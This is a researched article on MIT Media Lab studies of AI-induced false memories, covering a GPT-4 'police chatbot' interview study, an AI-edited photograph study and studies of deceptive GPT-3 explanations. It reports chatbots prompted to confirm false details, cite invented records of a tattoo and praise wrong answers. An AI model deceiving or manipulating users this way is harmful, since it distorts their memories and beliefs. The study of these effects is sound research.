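# MIT Media Lab experiments on generative AI and false memory: the chatbot studies and the photograph study reported in October 2026

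## What is a false memory, and how do experiments produce one?

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Psychologists have been producing false memories on purpose since the 1970s, often by showing people a film and then telling them something untrue about it. The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus did much of the founding work. In 2024 and 2025, Loftus and Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab published three experiments that kept the basic design and most of the vocabulary of that earlier research but used generative AI to supply the false information. In the interview study, a chatbot questioned people about a robbery video. In the photograph study, which made news in October 2026, AI tools altered photographs that people had already seen. In the article study, a chatbot misstated an article that people had read.

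### Remembering as reconstruction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that people fit a new experience into what they already know, so they partly rebuild it when they recall it rather than simply replaying it. This makes false memories less surprising. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, extended Bartlett's idea to what people learn after the event. On this account, a witness stores some features of an accident, later takes in more information about it (from a police officer's question, for example), and merges the two. When asked about the accident again, the witness forms an image from the merged material and answers from that image.

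The image may not show where each part of it came from. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for judging where a remembered detail came from, such as the event itself or something read later. *The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) proposed one way this judgment could fail. A person first stores a suggestion with a tag marking it as only a suggestion. The tag slowly decays while the content remains, and the person comes to mistake the content for experience. This was a hypothesis, and the study's data could not show a tag decaying.

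### The three-step experiment

In the standard experiment, participants witness an event, usually a film or a set of slides. Some of them then receive false information about it, and finally everybody takes the same memory test. *Creating False Memories* (Loftus, 1997) describes an example in which people watched a simulated car accident at an intersection with a stop sign, and half of them then received a suggestion that it was a yield sign. That half tended to report a yield sign later, while the others were much more accurate. Noba's textbook chapter *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases* shows how subtle the suggestion can be, with the question "How fast was the car traveling when it passed the yield sign?"

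The misinformation effect is the rise in memory errors after a person receives false information about an event they witnessed. People also make errors without being misled, so experiments measure the rise by comparing misinformed participants with a control group that receives no false information. In the Media Lab's interview study, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), the control group gave the false answer on 10.8% of the questions that counted, straight after the video.

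Test questions about the details that the experimenters tried to falsify are called critical items. Researchers usually mix them with questions about other details, because participants who notice the trick may start giving the answers they think the experimenter wants instead of answering from memory.

Many experiments also put a filler task, an unrelated chore, between the steps to take people's minds off what they saw and let the memory fade a little. A person with a weak memory of the original is less likely to notice that the new information contradicts it. In the photograph study, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues put the filler task between the original pictures and the altered ones. Without that gap, many participants would presumably have spotted the edits.

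### Two classic results: a verb and a barn

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars were going. Only the verb in the question varied, with nine students for each verb. Students asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 mph on average, compared with 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The actual speed had little influence. Students estimated an average of 37.7 mph for a crash staged at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one staged at 40 mph.

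There are two possible explanations for this result. The verb might have influenced students who were hesitating between 30 and 40 without changing their memory of the crash, or it might have made them remember a more violent crash. Loftus and Palmer reasoned that students who remembered a more violent crash should also remember other details that fit one, so they ran a second experiment to look for such a detail. They showed 150 students a film of less than a minute containing a four-second accident. Fifty students got the speed question with "smashed", fifty got it with "hit", and fifty, the control group, got no speed question. A week later, without seeing the film again, all of them answered ten questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but sixteen of the "smashed" students said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" students and six of the control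 group.

The result is famous but fairly modest. If about six people in fifty would falsely report glass anyway, "smashed" accounts for roughly ten more, and 34 of the fifty correctly said no. "Hit" had almost no effect. Loftus and Palmer also checked whether the speed estimates alone explained the difference. Among students who gave similar estimates, "smashed" still produced more false reports of glass than "hit", by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 18 points overall. So the verb seems to have done more than raise the speed estimates, though psychologists argued for years over whether such errors show a changed memory.

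"Smashed" is a loaded word but hardly a false one, since the cars did hit each other. In her 1975 paper, Loftus therefore turned to questions with a false presupposition, which take something untrue for granted. She ran four experiments on a total of 490 people. In one, 150 students watched a videotape of a car accident. Half then read a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, although the tape showed no barn. The other half read the same question without the barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second. The method is useful because readers take in the mention of the barn while they are busy estimating the car's speed.

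Another of the four experiments bears on whether people were simply repeating what they had read. Students watched a film of eight demonstrators disrupting a class, then answered a question that mentioned either four demonstrators or twelve. A week later, the "four" group recalled 6.40 people on average and the "twelve" group 8.85. Only 10% of each group gave the exact number from the question, and the averages still differed when Loftus left those people out (6.67 against 8.50). Most people seem to have recalled a number between the one in the film and the one suggested, roughly as a reconstruction account would predict.

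The last experiment tested whether mentioning an object was enough to make people later say they had seen it. Three groups of fifty watched a film, shot from inside a car, in which the car hits a baby carriage pushed by a man. The first group then answered 40 filler questions. The second answered those and five direct questions about things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" The third group's five extra questions were worded as if those things had been in the film, as in "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The table gives the share of each group that said yes when asked the direct questions a week later.

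| Item not in the film | Filler questions only | Direct question | False presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Center line on the country road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Mentioning an object raised the average, but the difference between the direct group and the control group was not statistically significant. Presupposing the object had a clear effect on all five items. The results for the woman with the carriage are the best example I know of in these papers of why a control group is needed. More than half of the misinformed group said they had seen her, but so did a quarter of the control group.

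### Wrong details and invented events

All of these errors concern a detail of something that people really watched. In an experiment usually called "Lost in the Mall", Loftus and Pickrell tested whether people could come to remember a whole event that never happened. They sent 24 people a booklet of four stories from their own childhoods, supposedly all from a close relative. Three stories were true. The false one described how the participant, aged about five, got lost in a mall or department store, cried, and returned to the family with an elderly woman's help. The relative had supplied plausible details, such as where the family shopped, and had confirmed that nothing like this had happened.

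Participants wrote down what they remembered of each story and then went through two interviews, one to two weeks apart. In the booklet, seven claimed some memory of the false event, and six (25%) still did in the interviews. On a ten-point scale of clarity, the false event averaged 2.8 at the first interview and 3.6 at the second, compared with 6.3 for the same people's true memories. With six cases, Loftus and Pickrell could claim little more than what they called an "existence proof", and they made no claim about how many people are susceptible.

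In *Lost in the Mall Again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Their coders found a false memory in 15% of participants after the booklet, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. The interviewers encouraged people to imagine and speculate when they could not recall, which may explain the increase. The 35% included 27% with partial memories and 8% with full ones. When the researchers asked directly, only 14% of participants said they remembered getting lost. Another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it.

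Two British psychologists, Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, reanalyzed the transcripts and described their findings in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*. They broke the story into six core details and found that nobody recalled all six. About half of the people with a supposed false memory had really been through something similar, such as getting lost in another shop. Andrews and Brewin accepted five cases where the original team had counted 43, which lowers the rate from 35% to 4%. The reply *Still Lost in the Mall* disputes the 4% figure, arguing that if memory is reconstructive, false memories should contain scraps of real ones, so excluding such cases excludes much of the phenomenon.

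That objection seems right, but it does not make the 35% reliable. Szojka, Block and La Rooy point out in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (2025) that coders in both analyses often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the lowest scores were 0.60 for the replication and 0.49 for the reanalysis. The 14% from participants' own answers may be the most useful single number because it does not depend on how a coder reads a transcript, although a yes or no also leaves out a good deal.

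Plausibility probably matters as well, since getting lost is an ordinary childhood mishap. But experiments can also produce false memories of stranger events. The psychologist Ira Hyman told students that they had once spilled a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. Loftus reports that by the third interview, 25% remembered something about it.

Szojka and colleagues would reserve "false memory" for entire invented events and call a wrong detail in a true memory a "flawed memory". The Media Lab papers define false memory more broadly, as recollections that differ significantly from what happened, and their experiments all concern details rather than entire events. "Lost in the Mall" reports a percentage of people, whereas the 29.2% in Loftus's last experiment is a percentage of answers, so it does not mean that 29.2% of people acquired a false memory.

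### Why researchers ask about confidence

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a person who guesses "yes" from one who vividly recalls a barn, so researchers often also ask how sure people are of each answer. These ratings show whether a misinformed group is confident in its errors or unsure of them. The Media Lab team collected them too. Chan and colleagues found that after a session with the generative chatbot, whose replies a language model writes during the conversation, people were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group.

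The difference matters in practice because courts are unlikely to accept memory evidence unless the witness confidently endorses it, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), a university statement on the reanalysis. A hesitant error may therefore never reach a jury. The false memories in the Irish replication were mostly hesitant. Even participants who said they remembered getting lost rated their willingness to testify to it at 5.27 out of 10, compared with 7.24 for their true memories.

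Murphy and colleagues also gave interview extracts to 1,006 mock jurors. When the speaker had claimed to remember the false event, 70% of the jurors' judgments were that it had happened, compared with 58% when the speaker had claimed neither to remember the event nor to believe in it. Much of their credulity therefore had little to do with the false memory. The jurors had no warning that any of the stories might be untrue, and, as Szojka and colleagues object, they heard no cross-examination.

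## Which experiments did the Media Lab run, and when?

All three experiments were public by April 2025. The study that several outlets presented as new in October 2026 is the photograph study, which the team had posted as a preprint just over two years earlier. (A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors put online themselves, usually before a journal or conference has reviewed it.)

| Date | Event |
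|---|---|
| August 2024 | The team posts the interview study as a preprint |
| September 2024 | The team posts the photograph study as a preprint |
| 24 March 2025 | The article study appears in the proceedings of IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces |
| 25 April 2025 | The photograph study appears in the proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction |
| 15 October 2026 | The Washington Post reports on the photograph study |
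| 18–25 October 2026 | Other outlets cover it |

### From the first preprint to the last conference

Chan and colleagues tested 200 people in the interview study. Near the end of the preprint, they suggested that AI systems that produce images, video and sound might affect memory even more than a chatbot does. The photograph study, also with 200 people, came out a month later, so the team was almost certainly working on both at once.

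In the photograph preprint, Pataranutaporn and colleagues said they believed theirs was the first study of how manipulated videos affect false memories. That claim is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which cites earlier research on deepfakes and false memories in politics. They argue more convincingly for a narrower distinction, that deepfakes are typically complete fabrications, whereas they studied small changes to pictures people had already seen.

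The article study followed at the IUI conference in Cagliari, Italy. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) divided 180 people into five groups and compared honest and misleading versions of a summary and a chatbot. A month later, the photograph study appeared at CHI in Yokohama, Japan. The abstract of Pataranutaporn and colleagues' final version has the same four groups of fifty and the same main results as the 2024 preprint.

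### The photograph study in the news of October 2026

Maes discussed her team's research with the Washington Post for the newspaper's report of 15 October 2026. Three days later, Yildirim (2026) described the experiment for the technology site Gizmodo in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*. Participants looked at a series of photographs and took a break. Some then saw the same photographs again, while others saw versions altered by AI. The second group did worse on a later memory test and was too confident in its errors.

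In the photograph study, 200 participants saw 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw either the originals again or another version of the set. The researchers' AI edits included adding a military vehicle, changing a woman's expression and removing melting ice. Participants then answered questions about the originals and rated their confidence. Yildirim's account omits the two groups that saw AI-generated clips, but it does not conflict with the 2024 preprint. MIT Media Lab's page on the false-memory research lists no other photograph experiment and no later false-memory experiment.

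News outlets had also covered the study before the Post's October 2026 report. The lab's list of press coverage includes a New Scientist article from 26 September 2024, "AI tweaks to photos and videos can alter our memories". Flam (2025) wrote about the work by Loftus and the MIT researchers in an August 2025 Bloomberg column, *AI Doesn’t Just Lie — It Can Make You Believe It*.

The follow-up stories in October 2026 gave readers little chance of learning any of this. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called the study "a recent MIT study". The French site Clubic promoted Loupia's article, *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* (2026), with a reference to "recent experiments". Yildirim did not call the study new but gave no date for it. She dated another experiment, on invented political scandals, to "last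 year", which probably left readers thinking that Maes's study was more recent. InternetUA's *ШІ здатний змінювати спогади людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report of 25 October, gave no date either.

Part of the confusion may come from another experiment that was new. In September 2026, Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) covered research from Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which misleading AI summaries of a video cut people's accuracy from 84% to 45%. Loupia mentions a false summary of an accident video alongside the retouched photographs, and this is probably the same research. As far as the coverage shows, the Media Lab was not involved, but a story that combines this research with the photograph study could easily make both look recent.

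Some of the stories also exaggerated the result. The photograph study tested memory only for details of pictures, but Leong wrote that AI was convincing people to remember events that never took place, and Loupia made much the same claim in a title. In the paper, the group most confident in its false memories was 1.19 times as confident as the control group, but InternetUA reported that participants had "absolute confidence" in their false memories.

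Hedrih (2026) reported the article study for the psychology site PsyPost, in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, more than nine months after the study came out. Hedrih named the 2025 conference proceedings that contain the study, so readers could still tell when it was published.

The date also matters for interpreting the results because the team used AI tools from 2024. In the interview study, GPT-4 generated the chatbot's replies. For the photograph study, the researchers edited pictures with Adobe Photoshop's AI features and animated them with Dream Machine, Luma's video generator. Newer tools may produce edits that are harder to notice, but the news story from October 2026 describes a 2024 experiment, so it can't be used to determine whether such edits would lead to more false memories.

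### Memory aids from the same group

Maes's group at the Media Lab, Fluid Interfaces, also builds devices meant to help people remember. One, Memoro, uses a language model to assist its wearer during a conversation. *Gaze Archive* (2025), a paper on smart glasses, describes Memoro as running on a bone-conduction headset, which sends sound through the skull and leaves the ears open. The wearer can ask it for information or use a mode in which it infers from the conversation what the wearer needs to recall. A second device, MemPal, uses sensors and spoken questions to help older adults find objects at home.

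*REMORA* (2026), a paper on a different memory assistant, reports that in the test of Memoro, short answers raised people's confidence in their recall without making the conversation worse. That is a benefit if the answers are right, but the generative chatbot in the interview study raised people's confidence in wrong answers. Confidence alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a memory aid works.

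People increasingly use photographs and videos as memory aids, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that this may change how people remember, especially once AI starts altering the files. They mention phone features that remove unwanted objects or combine the best parts of several shots. Someone who later looks at such a picture to recall the day may have no original to check it against.

The photograph paper opens with the question of whether readers would use a device that made their worst day look better. In both that paper and the interview paper, the team suggests that deliberate changes to memory might one day help people with post-traumatic stress disorder. None of the three experiments tested a treatment, so this remains speculation.

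### Deceptive explanations

Some of the same researchers had already studied how AI can persuade people of falsehoods. In September 2022, in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 128 people to rate 14 news headlines, some true and some false, on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After rating each headline, participants read an explanation written by the language model GPT-3 and rated the headline again. Honest explanations supported the correct answer, and deceptive ones supported the wrong answer. The researchers turned the ratings into a weighted accuracy score.

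| Headlines | Before any explanation | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Averaged over the two rows, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24, which fits the phrase "just as convincing" in the title. Most of that drop was on false headlines, where people had started out more accurate.

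The researchers also told some participants that the explanations came from a human fact-checker and others that they came from an AI system. Accuracy was 56.1% with the human label and 57.6% with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also trusted the two supposed fact-checkers almost equally.

A much larger version followed in August 2024, the same month as the interview preprint. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people who passed an attention check rate 20 statements each. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. The version presented at CHI in 2025 covers only the headlines, with 589 participants and 11,780 observations.

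This time the researchers could separate the effect of an explanation from that of a verdict alone. Some participants learned only whether the AI system considered a headline true or false, while others also read its reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that a wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more when it came with reasons. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, a stronger result than in 2022. They had less effect when the reasons did not logically support the verdict.

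MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the CHI paper, reports that people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more influenced by the deceptive explanations. The researchers had GPT-3 write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline, ranked them automatically and kept the best ones that passed their checks. Ordinary chatbot answers aren't selected this way, so the experiment probably shows deceptive explanations at close to their most effective.

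These experiments measured belief in claims about the world, and most participants presumably could not tell from experience whether a given headline was true. In the false-memory experiments, participants had seen the video or photographs, or read the article, shortly before the test. Their errors are more surprising because they could compare the false information with what they had seen or read themselves.

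### Who did the work

The three false-memory papers have four authors in common: Pat Pataranutaporn, Samantha Chan, Maes and Loftus. Pataranutaporn and Maes also worked on the deceptive-explanations research from the start. A technical error left Maes's name off the CHI paper's author list, and a note in the paper asks readers to include it.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and Aditya Suri designed the interview study and are credited as equal contributors. They built it, ran it and analyzed the results with Wazeer Zulfikar. Maes and Loftus supervised, gave feedback and edited the manuscript. Members of the Media Lab's funding consortium paid for the research, and two authors had fellowships, one from the Thai technology company KBTG and one from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

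The photograph and article studies share a slightly different team. Pataranutaporn is the first author of both, and Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok, who was at the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce in Bangkok, is the second. The other authors are Chan, Loftus and Maes. First authors in this field usually lead the work, so Pataranutaporn probably led both studies.

Loftus had a supervisory role, and the interview study also adapts the misleading questions from her 1975 experiments. She told The Atlantic in August 2024 that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, whether a person or an AI system does it. The barn question used this technique. She also warned that when a chatbot responds positively to an answer, as chatbots tend to do, people are more likely to accept that answer whether or not it is true.

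The lab presents the interview, photograph and article studies, in that order, as "three interconnected studies". It says the photograph study extended the first experiment from conversation to pictures, and the article study then looked at what happens when someone uses a chatbot to mislead people on purpose. That is a fair account of how the topics fit together, but the lab also concludes that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". None of the three experiments included a human interviewer or photographs edited by hand, so they don't directly measure whether AI distorts memory more than people using older methods could.

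## What happened when a chatbot questioned witnesses to a robbery?

In the interview study, Chan and colleagues adapted the technique behind Loftus's barn question for a chatbot. They showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery and then tried to mislead them about five details, using an online survey for some participants and a chatbot for others. Immediately afterward, people who had talked to the generative chatbot gave the false answer on 36.4% of the critical items, compared with 10.8% for the control group. A week later, the chatbot group's rate had barely changed, but the control group's had nearly doubled, and most of the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

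### The video, the questions and the four groups

The researchers recruited English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website where people sign up to join studies. They had decided in advance to have 50 people per group, and they replaced the 39 who failed attention checks. As a cover story, they told participants they wanted to learn what happens when people view video coverage of a crime.

All participants watched silent security-camera footage of a real robbery at a Sayford Supermarket on 6 April 2019. The video lasted two and a half minutes, and they could not pause it. They then rated their emotional state, played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes as a filler task, and were randomly assigned to one of four groups.

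The control group got no questions at this stage. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video in Google Forms, five of them misleading. The two chatbot groups answered the same questions in a chat window. The researchers had told them they would be talking to an AI police chatbot. The pre-scripted chatbot asked a question, waited for the answer and moved on to the next. The generative chatbot also responded to the answers with comments written by GPT-4.

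Each misleading question presupposed one false detail.

| False detail | What the misleading question asked |
|---|---|
| A car | Whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car |
| A knife | Whether the male customer resisted when the robber brandished a knife |
| A backpack | Whether the robber tried to steal anything else after putting the cash into a backpack |
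| A brown hoodie | Whether the cashier, threatened with a gun, handed the money to the robber in a brown hoodie |
| A tattoo | Whether the customer at the counter got down on the ground when the robber with the tattoo threatened them |

The preprint's opening illustration shows a person who witnesses a knife crime and is then asked about a nonexistent gun. In the experiment, the false detail was the knife.

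Participants then did a second filler task, rated how demanding the session had been, and took the memory test. The test had 25 questions, including five critical items such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes". Any answer on the "yes" side of the midpoint counted as a false memory, so a 5 counted as much as a 7. A week later, 194 of the 200 took the same test again.

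The control group in Chan and colleagues' study heard nothing false, but its members also were not asked the 20 harmless questions and took the memory test sooner, since a session with the generative chatbot lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Any comparison with this group therefore mixes the effect of false information with the effect of answering questions at all. In Loftus's last experiment of 1975, by contrast, the control group answered 40 filler questions.

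The comparison between the two chatbots is cleaner because the main difference between the groups was the feedback. Both groups saw the same questions in the same kind of window and believed they were talking to a police chatbot.

### The chatbot's instructions

The GPT-4 chatbot asked the same fixed list of questions as the survey, and only its comments varied from person to person. This contradicts Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whom MIT News quotes as writing that the chatbot seemed to get its power from tailoring each question to the person's earlier answers.

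The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write these comments, assessing each answer in at most 60 words. If the answer was correct, or agreed with the false detail in a misleading question, the chatbot was to use phrases like "in line with the evidence". If the answer contradicted what the chatbot was treating as fact, it was to use phrases like "not consistent with what most people said". The researchers also encouraged it to confirm events in detail, adding its own observations, and to stress the importance of specific details for understanding the crime. To keep the conversation from sounding repetitive, they included the request for detail only 80% of the time and the request for emphasis only 20%.

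On the 20 harmless questions, the chatbot was supposed to judge answers against what happened in the video. Participants would therefore have received mostly accurate feedback, which may have made the false feedback more believable.

Chan and colleagues print two exchanges. In the first, the chatbot asked about the security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, and the participant typed "yes". Strictly speaking, that was an answer about the camera. The chatbot replied that it was correct and repeated that the robbers had dropped off the car there. It went on to suggest that the camera had probably recorded their vehicle and perhaps their faces, called this potentially key evidence, and praised the participant's attention to detail. (The reply has 72 words, so GPT-4 did not keep strictly to its limit.)

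By the end of this exchange, the participant had read about the car three times, once in the question and twice in the reply. Repetition alone can make misinformation more effective. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of fifty years of research on the misinformation effect, describes an experiment in which people watched a burglary and a police chase, then received false information either once or three times during questioning. Three exposures clearly produced more errors. Part of the generative chatbot's advantage could therefore come simply from restating the false detail, which requires little conversational skill. Earlier research also found that confirming feedback from human interviewers increases false memories.

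In the second exchange, the chatbot asked about the robber with the tattoo, and the participant answered, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have". It added that the tattoo might have been hard to notice and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. On the memory test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo on one of the robbers.

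The suggestion in that reply that most people missed the tattoo probably matters as much as the contradiction. Not remembering a tattoo is evidence against one only if you would have noticed it. The suggestion therefore took away the participant's best reason for doubt, and it let the participant give in without feeling like a bad witness.

The researchers picked out this one exchange, though, and don't say how many people objected to a false detail and later reported it anyway. The participant may also have been deferring to the supposed police records rather than remembering a tattoo.

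Chan and colleagues partly attribute their results to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to go along with what users believe. That fits the first exchange reasonably well, but in the second the chatbot disagreed with a user who was right, because it had been prompted to. A remark by Loftus in The Atlantic, excerpted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, fits both exchanges better: "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them."

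The prompt also limits how far the results apply to ordinary chatbots. A police department could easily produce something like the car exchange by accident if an officer wrote a careless question and an agreeable chatbot confirmed the answer. A chatbot seems less likely to invent records of a tattoo unless someone had instructed it to mislead people or given it false information about the case.

### False answers right after the session

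The table gives the average number of false memories per person, out of five. The percentages are the same numbers divided by five.

| Group | Right after the session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

In the first test, all three questioned groups had significantly more false memories than the control group. The P values were 0.006 for the survey, 0.001 for the pre-scripted chatbot and less than 0.0001 for the generative chatbot. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. The generative chatbot also produced significantly more false memories than the survey (P = 0.012) and the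 pre-scripted chatbot (P = 0.040). Chan and colleagues had registered both predictions in advance.

The survey and the pre-scripted chatbot did not differ significantly in the number of false memories they produced (P = 0.594). Moving the questions from a form to a chat window and attributing them to the police had no detectable effect. This fits poorly with one explanation in the preprint, that chatbots are more engaging and so lead people to store the false information more firmly. Chan and colleagues support that explanation by saying that both chatbots produced significantly more false memories than the survey, but their test found this only for the generative chatbot.

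So the extra false memories among people who used the generative chatbot probably came from its feedback. The difference was about half a false memory per person (1.82 compared with 1.34), a fairly large effect for a few dozen words after each answer.

The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the others, however. Four groups make six pairs to compare, and each extra comparison raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so researchers adjust the P values. The preprint's results section uses the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment, but its methods section names the stricter Bonferroni adjustment. Based on the published values, the difference between the generative chatbot and the survey would still be significant under Bonferroni, though only just (P of about 0.046), but the difference between the generative and pre-scripted chatbots would not (P of about 0.20).

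The Bonferroni correction is arguably too strict for two comparisons that the team had predicted. Still, a result that depends on the choice of correction needs replication, ideally with more than 50 people per group.

### A share of answers, not of people

The 36.4% is a share of answers. Fifty people answered five critical items each, which makes 250 answers, and 91 of them were false.

The abstract of the preprint describes the figure correctly as a share of responses, and so does the MIT Media Lab page on the research. But the results section has 36.4% of "users" being misled. One of the study's first authors made the same slip on a project page, *AI and False Memories (Bachelor’s Thesis)*, which gives the figure as a share of participants. (According to that page, the team submitted the paper to the journal Science Advances in August 2024. The Media Lab's page still lists it as a preprint.)

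In her Bloomberg column, Flam wrote that about a third of the participants who got misleading questions later recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car. That may be roughly true of the generative chatbot group, but the preprint doesn't give separate rates for the five details. Far more or far fewer people could have misremembered the car than the tattoo. The brown hoodie looks like an especially easy mistake, since other questions on the list mention robbers in green and gray hoodies.

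The share of people in the generative chatbot group with at least one false memory was considerably higher than 36.4%. Chan and colleagues do not report this share, but their averages and standard deviations imply that it was at least 70%, compared with between 28% and 42% in the control group. That is still a large difference, but the ratio is smaller than the threefold difference in the preprint's abstract because many people in the chatbot group had two or more false memories.

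### One week later

Right after the session, the generative chatbot group had about 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group. A week later it had 1.8 times as many. The ratio fell because the control group's false memories rose from 0.54 to 1.02 per person, while the chatbot group's did not fall. The gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points.

Both figures are accurate, but "three times as many" applies only to a test taken within minutes. The later figure would matter more to a court, since witnesses usually testify long after the event. The photograph study's main result is also a ratio to a control group, and the size of both ratios depends partly on how many mistakes people make without any false information.

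The supplement to the preprint compares the groups directly at one week, and the results are much weaker than in the first test.

| Comparison | P right after the session | P one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot and control | < 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Generative chatbot and survey | 0.012 | 0.148 |
| Generative chatbot and pre-scripted chatbot | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Survey and control | 0.006 | 0.093 |
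| Pre-scripted chatbot and control | 0.001 | 0.123 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot and survey | 0.594 | 0.678 |

After a week, only the difference between the generative chatbot and control groups remained significant. The generative chatbot group still had about eight percentage points more false memories than the survey and pre-scripted chatbot groups, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of eight points. But there was no longer good evidence that the generative chatbot caused more false memories than a misleading survey.

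Only the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the online form, and the difference was significant only in the first test. Summaries of the study tend to leave this out. Loftus and colleagues, for example, write in their review that the AI chatbots produced more false memories than a more conventional method of interviewing (the online form), and that the false memories persisted.

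Chan and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the one-week data. They suggest that false memories from a chatbot may be more stable, because false memories increased significantly in the control group (P = 0.003) and the survey group (P = 0.010) but not in the two chatbot groups. I don't think the numbers support this very well, because the pre-scripted chatbot group started higher and finished at nearly the same level, 28.4% against 29.2% for the survey group.

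The average number of false memories in the generative chatbot group stayed about the same between the two tests, but many individual scores may have changed. To compare the tests, the researchers used a method that excludes people whose number of false memories stayed the same. The statistic and P value they report fit a calculation that included about 27 of the group's 49 people. If that count is right, more than half of the group had a different number of false memories the second time, and the increases and decreases cancelled out.

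Forgetting is the obvious explanation for why the control group got so much worse, and Chan and colleagues also mention source monitoring errors. Nobody had given this group any suggestions to confuse with the video, except perhaps in the memory test itself, which asked about a car, a backpack and a tattoo, and referred to "the knife" as if there had been one. A week later, some people may have recognized these things without remembering that they knew them only from the test.

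Loftus's experiment with the baby carriage gives this idea a little support. The group asked directly about missing objects later gave more false "yes" answers than the control group, though not significantly more. The interview study had no group that took only the one-week test, which would have helped to separate forgetting from the effect of the first test.

After a week, the survey group's rate was 29.2%, exactly what Loftus found for false presuppositions in the 1975 experiment. Chan and colleagues present their result as consistent with hers, but the match is partly a coincidence because the control groups' rates were so different. Loftus's questions added about 21 percentage points to her control group's rate, while the misleading survey added only about 9.

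The experiment may also underestimate how much misleading questions could affect real witnesses. Participants encountered the false information a few minutes after the video, when their memories were fresh. Police often question witnesses days or weeks after a crime, and Loftus and colleagues report that people accept misinformation more readily after a long delay.

### How confident were people in their false memories?

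The researchers calculated confidence from the seven-point scale rather than asking about it separately. A false answer's confidence score was its distance above the midpoint, so a 5 scored 1, a 6 scored 2 and a 7 ("Definitely Yes") scored 3. The table gives the average scores, along with the scores for true memories.

| Group | False memories, right after | False memories, one week | True memories, right after | True memories, one week |
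|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.48 | 0.68 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Survey | 0.84 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 2.14 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.14 | 2.01 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.02 | 1.12 | 2.26 | 2.16 |

The claim that the generative chatbot made people about twice as confident in their false memories comes from the first column, where 1.02 is just over twice 0.48. In the first test, all three questioned groups scored significantly higher than the control group but did not differ significantly from one another.

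An answer has to be at least a 5 to count as a false memory, so no false memory can score less than 1, yet most of these averages are below 1. They must include zeros, most likely from participants who had no false memories.

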